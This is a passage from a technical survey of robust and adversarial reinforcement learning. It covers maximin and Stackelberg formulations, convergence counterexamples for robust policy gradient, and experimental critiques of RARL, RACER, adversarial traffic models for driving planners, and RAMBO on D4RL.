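$$\max_\pi \min_P V_P^\pi \;\le\; \min_P \max_\pi V_P^\pi$$

Suppose there are two policies and two models. One policy earns 10 in the first model and 0 in the second, and the other does the opposite. If the agent chooses a policy before the adversary chooses a model, the agent gets 0. If the adversary chooses first, the agent gets 10. If both may choose by a coin flip, the agent gets 5 on average in either order.

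The order in which the policy and model are chosen makes no difference if the value is concave in the policy's parameters and convex in the model's, under mild further conditions. The value does not have this property when the policy and model are neural networks, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out. For example, averaging the weights of two policy networks does not produce a policy that behaves like each of them half the time.

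Alternating updates do not follow this order, since each side treats the other as fixed when it updates. Without coin flips, the example above produces an endless cycle in which the agent picks the policy that suits the current model, the adversary switches models, and the agent switches policies in response. The measured value is 10 after each of the agent's updates and 0 after each of the adversary's, so measuring it just after a policy update badly overestimates the worst case.

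*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the exact problem has a robustly optimal policy with one fixed action per state, and every policy has a worst-case model that does not change over time. In that setting the adversary minimises separately at each state and action, as in robust dynamic programming. The proof does not guarantee that gradient updates will find the solution.

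### What a local equilibrium promises

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower gives its best response. Both Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues make the policy the leader. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither side can gain by changing its choice while the other's stays fixed. Huang and colleagues adapt a standard result that if the follower always has a unique best response, the leader does at least as well in a Stackelberg equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium.

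A leader that anticipates the response needs a different gradient. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, and let $\phi(\theta)$ be the parameters of the model that the follower chooses in response. The effect of a small change in $\theta$ on the return $J$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}$$

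Alternating updates use only the first term. The second accounts for how the model will shift when the policy changes. It is zero if the follower minimises $J$ itself and has reached an unconstrained minimum, because $\partial J/\partial\phi = 0$ there. It matters when the follower has not yet reached its minimum for the current policy, or when a penalty for fitting the data badly keeps it from fully minimising $J$. Adversarial world models usually include such a penalty.

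The extra term takes a lot of computation because it requires second derivatives of the follower's loss. Huang and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a network with 100,000 weights, a full table of second derivatives has 10 billion entries, so practical versions use approximations.

Chen and colleagues base their convergence claim on a 2020 theorem by Fiez and colleagues about local Stackelberg equilibria. At these equilibria, the leader's choice is the best in some neighbourhood, given the follower's best response within its own neighbourhood. If training starts close enough to such an equilibrium, the updates converge to it with probability 1, provided that the gradient estimates are unbiased, the step sizes shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and the leader's steps do not become too large relative to the follower's.

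Chen and colleagues call these conditions mild, which seems generous, because nobody can easily check whether a randomly initialised policy starts close enough to an equilibrium whose location is unknown. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because the equilibrium is only local. In the earlier example, the adversary stopped at a model in which the policy was worth 40, although another permitted model would have reduced its value to 10. That policy and model can still form a local Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower's response is the best nearby. The theorem does not bound the inner optimisation error, so it does not provide the $e$ that the proof above requires. Chen and colleagues' performance bound, described in the previous section, applies to a policy that solves the maximin problem globally, and convergence to a local equilibrium does not establish that the policy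 does so.

### Adversarial training in linear systems

Linear control problems are simple enough to show when adversarial training works. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the agent's control and $w_t$ is the adversary's disturbance. The agent pays a cost that grows with the squares of the state and the control, while the adversary pays for the square of its disturbance. Both sides choose their actions in proportion to the state, so $u_t = -Kx_t$ and $w_t = -Lx_t$. Training adjusts $K$ and $L$.

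Zhang and colleagues tested the popular scheme in which the policy and the adversary take turns improving. Even with exact gradients, it failed on a system with a single state variable. Without control or disturbance, the state grows 2.7-fold at each step. The initial policy, $K = -4.6$, shrinks it to 63% of its size at each step when there is no disturbance. But the adversary can apply a disturbance strong enough to stop the state from shrinking, so the policy's worst-case cost is infinite. Training the adversary made the system unstable.

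The agent therefore has to start from a policy that is robustly stabilising, which roughly means that the adversary's penalty for any disturbance strong enough to destabilise the system would exceed its gain. Even from such a policy, badly arranged updates can destabilise the system. Zhang and colleagues started from the robustly stabilising policy $K = -6.6$ and trained the adversary until it converged to its best response, $L = -2.56$. They then held that response fixed and trained the agent against it, and the system again became unstable.

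This is probably because, at $L = -2.56$, the adversary incurs a penalty of about 13.6 for each unit of squared state, whereas the agent incurs a cost of only 1 for the state itself, plus the cost of its control. The agent can therefore lower its net cost by controlling the system less and letting the state persist, so that the adversary keeps incurring its penalty. It exploits a fixed adversary much as a planner exploits a fixed model.

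Zhang and colleagues fixed this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the adversary to its best response, and the outer loop then takes one small policy step. They prove that if the initial policy is robustly stabilising, every later policy is too, and the policies converge to the optimum. The error falls in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ policy updates. The proof assumes exact gradients, a small enough step size and an adversary that fully reaches its best response in every inner loop.

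In simulations, a single inner step per policy update also worked when the starting policy was robustly stabilising. However, Zhang and colleagues found cases in which a larger but finite number of inner steps failed, so a more thorough inner search is not always safer if it is still incomplete. They also show how to repair a bad starting policy by adjusting it until the system's maximum amplification of a suitably weighted disturbance is below 1. After this repair, training from $K = -4.6$ converged, even with simultaneous updates.

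*An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) drops the earlier assumption that the dynamics are known. It estimates them from data, builds a confidence set around the estimate, and selects a model for which the game is certain to have a solution. It proves a limit on the accumulated loss from learning, but assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs keep varying enough to reveal all of the dynamics. All these results depend on linear dynamics, so they don't carry over directly to neural world models, but they show that alternating training can fail in a problem far simpler than the ones it is used for.

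### Robust policy gradient

Wang and colleagues consider problems with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm, DRPG, also uses nested loops, but it stops each inner search once its optimisation error is below a set tolerance. The tolerance must shrink by at least a factor of $\gamma$ with each policy update, so early updates can use a rough estimate of the worst case but later ones need a nearly exact one. Otherwise, they warn, inner errors could stop the outer loop from converging. According to their main theorem, DRPG comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value after a number of policy updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by 16.

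Each inner search has its own bound, which covers convex rectangular sets. To reach an inner error of $\epsilon_k$, the number of gradient steps that guarantees success is

$$\frac{32\,\gamma\, S^3 A\, D^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon_k^2}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $D$ measures how much more often a policy can visit a state than the starting distribution does. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a uniform starting distribution, $D$ is at most 10. Values then range from 0 to 10, and the bound asks for about 580 trillion steps to reduce the inner error to 0.1. The algorithm does far better than this in practice. On randomly generated problems, 50 for each setup, its error fell towards zero when Wang and colleagues compared it with robust dynamic programming.

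*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a faster inner loop. It proves that, under its conditions, the adversary's error shrinks by a constant factor with each step. If the factor were 0.9, reducing the error a thousandfold would take 66 steps. When the bound on the number of steps grows with $1/\epsilon_k^2$, the same reduction multiplies that bound by a million.

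Two sets of counterexamples disprove Wang and colleagues' claim that their outer loop converges for any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, as long as the inner search is accurate enough. The claim fails even when the inner optimisation error is zero. Li's (2025) counterexample, in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses only two models. In a version restated in terms of rewards, an agent goes left or right, sees a red or blue light, and then presses a button or waits. Its second choice can depend only on the light. Going right and pressing earns 1, going left and waiting earns 0, and the other two combinations earn −1. In one model, left leads to red and right to blue, and in the other the colours are swapped.

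The best policy always goes right and presses, which earns 1 in both models. Suppose training has instead reached the policy that always goes left and waits. If the agent knew that left leads to red, it would never see blue, so it could switch its response to blue from waiting to pressing without losing reward. Going right would then increase its reward. But the adversary can choose the model in which left leads to blue, where pressing in response to blue loses 1. Any small change to the policy lowers its worst-case value, so gradient updates leave that value stuck at 0. To reach the best policy by gradual changes, the agent would have to pass through policies with a worst-case value of −1/3 or less.

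Li also proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard with just two models, although computing a given policy's worst case takes only two ordinary evaluations. For policies that don't randomise, the proof uses a series of choices, each of which adds a penalty under one model or the other. The worst-case total is the larger of the two sums, so finding the best policy means dividing the penalties between the models as evenly as possible, which is known to be hard.

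Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give another example with two models, in which gradient updates get stuck at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy's is only 0.1. They trace the false claim to Wang and colleagues' paper and to Kitamura's own earlier work. The counterexamples also cast doubt on later results, insofar as those results cover equally general sets. For instance, *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the nested-loop approach to the softmax policies common in practice and claims global convergence.

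Kitamura and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives for sets that are rectangular across both states and actions, and for any problem in which each policy has a single worst-case model. They list the question as open when the adversary's choices are independent across states but may be linked across actions, which is the main setting of Wang and colleagues' paper. Li sketches a repair for convex sets of this kind but does not give a full proof.

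Uniqueness matters because the worst-case value can have a kink where two models tie for worst, and no single gradient there describes the effect of every small change in the policy. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) uses a different kind of uncertainty set but has the same difficulty, and it obtains an explicit gradient only when the solutions to its inner problem are unique. For a finite set of models, uniqueness is a very strong condition. Li proves that it requires the same model to be the worst for every policy, which turns the robust problem into an ordinary one.

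Uehara and Sun's set of models for offline data is not rectangular, so the remaining theorem would apply only if every policy had a unique worst-case model. Li notes that this is hard to verify for general sets because there are no dynamic programming equations to check it with.

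## Experiments with an adversary that disturbs the simulator

The theorems above do not establish how close a neural network adversary comes to the worst case, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The earliest experiments with deep networks kept the simulator's equations fixed and let the adversary disturb the simulated robot. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained robots while a second network pushed on their bodies. Most later work on adversarial training of policies builds on their method, RARL. Pinto and colleagues take the underlying idea from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that treats modelling errors as disturbances chosen by an opponent, and they credit Morimoto and Doya with bringing it into reinforcement learning in 2005.

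### How RARL works

RARL is a game between the policy that researchers want to train, called the protagonist, and an adversary. At each time step both networks receive the state. The protagonist chooses motor commands $a_t$, the adversary chooses forces $w_t$ at fixed points on the robot's body, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The protagonist receives the reward and the adversary receives its negative, so the objective is

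$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \mu(s_t),\quad w_t \sim \nu(s_t)$$

where $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's.

Both networks start with random weights. The algorithm runs the simulator with the current pair, updates the protagonist on the results, and repeats this for a set number of rounds while the adversary stays fixed. It then holds the protagonist fixed and trains the adversary in the same way. The two phases alternate until training ends. (RAMBO alternates similarly, with a learned model in place of the forces, and the previous section explained how such schemes can fail to converge.)

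The forces available to the adversary define the uncertainty set, and the maximum force sets its size. If the maximum is zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing its task. They choose the limit by judgement, whereas Uehara and Sun derive theirs from the data.

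Pinto and colleagues looked at what the adversary had learned in two of the tasks. One was to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed it further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the protagonist could have slowed down.

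### The original results

Pinto and colleagues used five simulated robots and trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. RARL used TRPO for both players. The table gives the rewards of the best policy from each method, tested with no disturbance.

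| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The best RARL policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, but slightly worse on Swimmer and Hopper. But RARL's average over all 50 runs was better on all four harder tasks, and its runs varied much less on Hopper. Adversarial training therefore seems to have helped on Swimmer and Hopper mainly by improving the weaker runs.

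For the disturbed test, Pinto and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, as the previous section recommended. RARL's policies held up better than the baseline's, although Pinto and colleagues point out that RARL's policies had trained against similar adversaries. The new adversary also pushed at the same points as the one used in training, so the test measured resistance to one kind of disturbance.

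The tests with changed physics are closer to the real goal. Pinto and colleagues trained each policy at standard mass and friction, then tested it at other values. The baseline's reward fell substantially when the friction changed, while RARL's fell less. On Hopper and HalfCheetah they varied mass and friction together, and RARL scored higher than the baseline in most combinations. They published these results, like those of the disturbed test, as graphs without a table of values.

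The experiments compare RARL only with a policy trained without disturbances. Random forces of the same size might have produced some of the benefit, and without a comparison to them it is hard to tell how much depended on the adversary's skill.

### Can a force stand in for a modelling error?

RARL rests on the premise that a difference between the simulator and reality acts like an extra force. This is exactly right in simple cases. Suppose a robot pushes a block along a frictionless track, and the block's mass is 1.0 kg in the simulator but 1.2 kg in reality. If the robot pushes with a force of 6 N, the real block accelerates at 5 m/s². The simulated block accelerates at the same rate if the adversary adds a force of −1 N.

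To imitate the heavier block, the adversary has to cancel a sixth of the force the robot commands, so a 12 N command requires a disturbance of −2 N. If the adversary is limited to 1.5 N, it can do this only for commands up to 9 N. A policy could then learn to rely on stronger commands, whose effect the adversary cannot weaken enough. If the task is to lift the block, such commands are unavoidable, because holding up 1.2 kg takes about 11.8 N.

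Raising the limit to 2 N would cover commands of 12 N, but it would also let the adversary push with 2 N when the robot commands no force, even though an error in the mass has no effect then. A fixed limit on force is therefore too small for some commands and too large for others. The adversary can also change its force from one moment to the next, which allows combinations of forces that no single mass or friction coefficient would produce. This creates the same excess pessimism as rectangular uncertainty sets.

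The adversary chooses its force at the same moment as the protagonist chooses its command, so it has to predict the command from the state. This works if the protagonist's policy is predictable. If the policy picks 6 N or −6 N at random, the adversary would need −1 N in the first case and 1 N in the second, but it can't predict which case will occur.

The adversary cannot reproduce some errors, however hard it pushes. Walker2d moves in a vertical plane and has six powered joints, so its motion has nine components: two directions of travel, the rotation of the whole body and six joint angles. The adversary applies forces to the two feet and so chooses only four numbers at each step, too few to reproduce an arbitrary error in nine accelerations. For example, it cannot imitate a stiff knee, which resists motion at one joint, because a push on the foot also loads the ankle and the hip.

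A push on the foot also can't imitate a hole in the ground, because pushing down only makes the simulated floor push back harder. Forces don't change how the robot's sensors measure its position, or the formula that computes the reward. Pinto and colleagues suggest that an adversary could be allowed to change mass or friction directly, which would handle some of these cases, but in their five tasks it only applied forces.

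### Later changes to the game

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues review how researchers have since modified RARL. Some changed the optimiser. For example, MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates to help training escape poor local equilibria. Others controlled the adversary's strength during training. CAT follows a hand-written schedule, while Reddi and colleagues' QARL, described above, starts with a nearly random adversary. A third group changed the objective, for example by discouraging actions on which several value estimates disagree.

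Wu and colleagues' own method, RACER, builds on QARL. Its first change concerns the adversary's reward. Let $r_p$ be the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ a measure of how close the robot is to losing control, based on quantities such as the height of its torso. The adversary receives

$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big)$$

and so loses reward when the robot is in a dangerous state. Suppose one pattern of pushes would leave the protagonist with a total reward of 20 but a total risk of 50, while another would leave it with a reward of 60 and no risk. RARL's adversary would choose the first. RACER's would choose the second, because $-60$ is better than $-70$.

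RACER weakens the attacks in risky states, on the argument that a robot that has already fallen over learns little from being pushed again. In a running task with a two-legged robot, Wu and colleagues found that this gave higher and less variable returns than strengthening the attacks in those states or ignoring risk. The drawback is that RACER's adversary no longer searches for the worst case, so in the example the inner optimisation error would be 40 even if the adversary learned perfectly.

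RACER's second change is a penalty on the squared difference between two value estimates, scaled by their typical size. Like QARL, RACER uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial disturbances increase the difference between the two estimates. If the true value is 50 and the networks estimate 40 and 60, SAC uses 40, which is too low.

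Wu and colleagues then froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over five runs.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
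| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but none of its leads over the next-best method exceeds 1.4 standard errors, so five runs are too few to establish the ranking. Wu and colleagues claim that RACER varies less between runs, but this is not true on Hopper-Stand, where its standard deviation is as large as its mean. The adversaries in MixedNE-LD and CAT act through the protagonist's own motors instead of pushing on the body, so the low scores of these two methods may partly reflect a different attack.

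In the cart-pole column, the limit on force left the attack with almost no effect. Wu and colleagues capped the adversary's force at 0.005, compared with 1.0 on the other tasks, to stop the policy from collapsing. Ordinary SAC, with no adversary in training or testing, also scored 498.5. But QARL scores only 295 on cart-pole in another of the paper's tables. That table appears to use the paper's main measure of robustness, the average reward over a range of masses, friction coefficients and similar properties, with no adversary.

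QARL also scored lower under changed physics than against the newly trained adversary on the other three tasks (214 versus 254, 93 versus 145, and 233 versus 293). If the two tables use the same policies, the score against the adversary was not a lower bound on performance even in the environments that Wu and colleagues chose for testing. The robustness score is an average, so the score in the worst of those environments must have been at least as low.

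### Traffic as the adversary

For a driving planner, the main unknown is what other road users will do. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), Nie, Mei and colleagues build the adversary from a learned model of traffic. Much like a language model, it chooses each road user's next movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 short motions. The planner chooses the car's own movements in the same way. Nie and colleagues make the traffic model adversarial by adding a signal that switches up to two road users from ordinary to hostile behaviour, and a penalty that keeps everyone else close to normal traffic.

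Training has two stages. In the first, Nie and colleagues freeze an existing planner, Plan-R1, and train the traffic model to lower its score. The score rewards progress and comfort and penalises collisions, near misses and speeding. One network picks the most promising road user in each scene to act as an attacker, and another decides whether a second attacker would make things worse. To measure how much an attacker contributed, they run the scene again with that road user behaving normally. If the planner scores 0.80 against both attackers and 0.90 when the first behaves normally, the first attacker contributed 0.10.

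In the second stage, they freeze the adversary and train the planner against it, mixing in ordinary traffic so that normal driving does not suffer. Each scene has a version with one attacker and a version with two. The loss gives extra weight to the version in which the planner does worse relative to Plan-R1. For example, if the two-attacker version has a probability of 0.1 and is the worse of the two, its weight rises to 0.4.

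Pinto and colleagues had advised against a fixed adversary, because the protagonist could overfit to its particular attacks. Nie and colleagues defend their choice with a theorem and an experiment. In the notation of the previous section, their bound on the inner optimisation error is

$$U(\pi) - W(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon_A + \delta_{\text{cov}} + 2\Lambda\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

The term $\varepsilon_A$ is how far the adversary fell short of the best attack of its own type on Plan-R1. The coverage gap $\delta_{\text{cov}}$ is the further damage that other permitted attacks could do. The last term accounts for changes to the planner since the adversary was frozen. In this term, $\epsilon$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new planners' choices in every state, and $\Lambda$ grows with the square of the number of steps.

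The proof in the previous section needed a bound of this kind because it limits the error for every planner near Plan-R1. However, $\varepsilon_A$ and $\delta_{\text{cov}}$ have no known values, and Nie and colleagues say that the coverage gap is not directly observable. The last term is also large. For 16 steps with scores between −1 and 1, no discounting and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about 38, while the total score can only range from −16 to 16.

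Nie and colleagues compared their two-stage method with one that alternates between updating the planner and updating the adversary, running each three times. The alternating method took 2.35 times as much computation, and one of its runs failed. On the hard test set of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, the two-stage method scored 80.05, the alternating method 78.30, and Plan-R1 77.45.

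### How different was the held-out adversary?

Nie and colleagues also tested the planner before and after training in simulated traffic, both ordinary traffic and traffic with a "held-out" adversary that was not used in the planner's training. The tail score is the average over the worst 20% of scenes.

| Planner | Ordinary traffic, mean score | Held-out adversary, mean score | Held-out adversary, tail score |
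|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9802 | 0.9679 | 0.8660 |
| After training | 0.9842 | 0.9798 | 0.9095 |

The tail score rose by 0.0435, about eleven times as much as the mean score did in ordinary traffic. We would expect this if the planner had learned to handle attacks in general. The evidence for that is weaker if the held-out adversary was similar to the one used in training, and the paper does not explain how the held-out adversary was trained. It could be the same network trained from a different random start, or it could have learned quite different attacks.

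In a separate comparison in the paper, the training adversary lowered the planner's mean score by 0.012 with one attacker and 0.020 with two. The held-out adversary lowered it by 0.025 and 0.040, about twice as much. The held-out adversary is therefore a harder test, but it may not be a different kind of opponent.

The figures are also inconsistent. In the separate comparison, the planner's tail score is 0.7802 against the held-out adversary and only 0.8421 even against the training adversary. This appears to be the same planner, since its mean score in ordinary traffic is again 0.9842, and according to the paper both comparisons use the same scenes. In a third table, the trained planner's tail score is 0.8919. Nie and colleagues do not explain these differences, which are up to three times as large as the reported gain.

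In a further test, the held-out adversary controlled the traffic for seven planners. Every planner's score fell, so the attacks also worked on planners other than the one used to train the adversary. That planner, Plan-R1, lost the most, at 4.15 points. Nie and colleagues' own planner lost 3.14 points. The other five lost less, between 1.25 and 3.03 points, even though they had never trained against adversarial traffic of this kind, but they also started from lower scores. About half of the simulated traffic's proposed movements failed a plausibility check and reverted to normal behaviour, which probably made the losses smaller.

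Tests without the adversary give clearer evidence that the training helped. InterPlan is a benchmark that adds hazards such as jaywalkers and accident sites to recorded scenes. Training raised the planner's InterPlan score from 56.64 to 58.74. On a set of 80 pedestrian scenarios that Nie and colleagues built, the score rose from 34.89 to 40.70. A planner based on hand-written rules, with no adversarial training, still scored higher on both, with 69.64 on InterPlan and 45.93 on the pedestrian scenarios.

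### One adversary or several

None of these experiments isolates overfitting to a single adversary, but Nie and colleagues came closest by changing the traffic model that the planner uses to predict what will happen next. The planner scored 80.05 on nuPlan's hard set with the adversary from training, 79.41 with ordinary traffic, and 79.29 with a held-out adversary. The benefit seems to depend on using the training adversary, but the differences are small given that scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.40.

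One remedy is to train against a population of adversaries, which Vinitsky and colleagues studied in 2020. Suppose policy A scores 90 against an adversary that pushes left and 20 against one that pushes right, while policy B scores 70 against both. Training against only the left-pushing adversary selects A, whose worst-case value is at most 20, but training against both selects B.

The adversaries must differ from one another, though, and the choice also depends on how their scores are combined. If nine adversaries push left and one pushes right, A has an average score of 83 and wins again. Taking the minimum score over the population would still select B, but an adversary outside the population might lower B's score further.

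Nie and colleagues used a very small population, with one-attacker and two-attacker scenes, and their results suggest that averaging is a real problem. When they replaced the extra weight on the worse version with an ordinary average, the score on nuPlan's hard set fell from 80.05 to 76.80 in one test and 77.85 in another. Plan-R1 had scored 77.45, so averaging removed all or nearly all of the benefit.

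More search with the same adversary can also expose attacks that training did not bring out. Nie and colleagues generated four versions of each adversarial scene and kept the one in which the planner scored lowest. The tail score fell from 0.776 to 0.599. The chosen scenes were about as realistic as before. The simulated vehicles strayed slightly less from the recorded paths, and collisions between other road users rose only from 0.081 to 0.090. Some of the drop in score may be luck, because the lowest of four random outcomes is lower than the average even when the attacks are equally good. But most of that randomness comes from the adversary itself, which generates the attackers' movements. Three extra samples per scene were therefore enough to find much more damaging traffic that the trained adversary could already produce but usually did not.

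## Experiments in which the learned model is the adversary

Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed on a few points of a robot's body, so it could imitate only some of the errors a model might make. In RAMBO, Rigter and colleagues instead use the learned model as the adversary, so it can change any prediction of the next state or reward, within what the network can represent.

### How RAMBO works

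RAMBO starts by fitting a nominal model. It trains seven neural networks by maximum likelihood and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 transitions held back from the dataset. For simulated walking robots, it also starts the policy off by behaviour cloning, which means training it to copy the actions in the dataset. It then repeats three steps 2,000 times:

1. It runs the current policy in the model for two or five steps from recorded states, using one of the five networks, chosen at random, for each run. The imagined transitions go into a pool that keeps only those from recent iterations.
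2. It makes 1,000 updates to the policy and to a critic, a network that estimates the value of taking each action in each state. These updates use the SAC algorithm on batches that are half real and half imagined.
3. It makes 1,000 updates to the model, which lower the policy's value while preserving the model's fit to the data.

The third step requires the gradient of the policy's value with respect to the model's parameters $\phi$. Rigter and colleagues call this the model gradient and derive it as follows:

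$$\nabla_\phi V_\phi^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V_\phi^\pi(s') - Q_\phi^\pi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \hat P_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\Big]$$

The average is over the states the policy visits in the model, the actions it takes there and the outcomes the model predicts. $Q_\phi^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, so the first bracket measures how much better a predicted outcome is than the average for that action. The second factor is the direction to change $\phi$ to make that outcome more likely. RAMBO moves against the gradient, which makes better-than-average outcomes less likely and worse-than-average ones more likely. If an action has an expected value of 50, and the model predicts one possible outcome worth 53 and another worth 46, the update lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second.

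These updates alone would make the model arbitrarily pessimistic, so RAMBO adds the usual maximum likelihood loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \lambda V_\phi^\pi - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \hat P_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.0003 in the main experiments. As a simple case, suppose the next state is a single number, its value increases linearly, and the model predicts a Gaussian distribution of fixed width. RAMBO rescales the bracketed term in the model gradient to have a standard deviation of 1 in each batch. At a state and action that the policy and the dataset visit equally often, the two parts of the loss then balance when the adversary has shifted the predicted mean below the best fit by $\lambda$ times the Gaussian's standard deviation, or 0.0003 of a standard deviation.

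Far from the data, the likelihood term does not directly oppose the adversary, so the prediction can keep getting worse as long as training continues. $\lambda$ controls how fast the model changes there, but not how far it can change. This fits what Rigter and colleagues observed when they tuned $\lambda$. When it was too small, the model changed too slowly for the adversarial updates to have any effect, and when it was too large, training could become unstable and the value estimates extremely negative.

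### Departures from the maximin problem

Rigter and colleagues motivate RAMBO with Uehara and Sun's theorem, but the algorithm differs from the problem that the theorem covers in several ways.

| The maximin problem | RAMBO |
|---|---|
| A multiplier optimised to enforce the limit $\xi$ | A fixed weight $\lambda$ |
| Squared total variation distance from the nominal model | Log-likelihood of the data |
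| The policy's exact value in each model | The critic's estimate |
| Any class of models that contains the true environment | Networks that output Gaussian distributions |
| Complete runs from the starting distribution | Runs of two or five steps from recorded states |
| The exact minimum for every policy | 1,000 gradient steps between rounds of policy updates |

A fixed weight penalises some policies too much and others too little, as the earlier calculation with three sensitivities showed. It also removes $\xi$ from the loss, so nothing ties RAMBO's range of models to the amount of data. In the one-dimensional case above, the shift of 0.0003 standard deviations gives a squared total variation distance of about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. Uehara and Sun's limit for a million transitions would be about $10^{-5}$ if the logarithm in their formula were 10 and its constant factor were 1. RAMBO's adversary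 may therefore change the model near the data much less than the theory allows, and even a perfectly trained adversary of this kind might not produce a lower bound on real performance.

A limit on the average squared total variation allows the adversary to be completely wrong about a few records. Using likelihood instead has a practical advantage, because its penalty keeps growing as a prediction gets worse. For a Gaussian prediction, moving the mean by $d$ standard deviations raises the penalty by $d^2/2$ on average, so an error of 10 standard deviations raises it by 50. However, the theorem for total variation doesn't apply to likelihood. The closest result for likelihood is the one for Uehara and Sun's CPPO-LR, but Chen and colleagues dispute its proof.

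The critic matters most because both the policy and the adversary rely on it. If it overrates a state that leads to disaster, the policy heads for that state, while the adversary steers imagined runs away from it, so those runs don't reveal the disaster. Short runs increase the reliance on the critic. With RAMBO's discount factor of 0.99 and equal rewards at every step, the first five steps account for less than 5% of the return, and the critic has to estimate the rest. Over many iterations, training can pass information about later events back through the critic's estimates, but that information is only as accurate as the estimates.

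### RAMBO's scores on D4RL

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Twelve datasets come from three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Each robot has a dataset from a random policy, one from a partly trained policy ("medium"), one from that policy's whole training history ("medium-replay"), and one that mixes medium and expert behaviour. The other six datasets come from AntMaze, in which a robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal.

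The table gives the total scores as of 2022. COMBO and MOReL also learn a model, while CQL and IQL learn directly from the data.

| Method | MuJoCo (12 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826.2 ± 33.8 | 67.0 ± 14.9 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 ± 40.4 | 37.8 ± 12.4 |
| RAMBO, no adversarial updates | 694.4 ± 56.5 | 45.8 ± 21.8 |
| MOReL | 773.0 | 0.0 |
| COMBO | 769.7 | 137.6 |
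| CQL | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| IQL | not tested on all 12 | 378.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 300.8 | 120.0 |

RAMBO had the highest MuJoCo total of the methods compared, but it did poorly on the three datasets with expert behaviour, where it totalled 245.3 against CQL's 307.0. On AntMaze it scored less than a fifth as much as IQL and did worse than copying the data. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may be too aggressive in the mazes and hit walls. Rescaling the model gradient could also hurt performance there. When rewards are rare, the critic may rate most outcomes almost equally, and rescaling would then magnify its noise to the size of a real signal.

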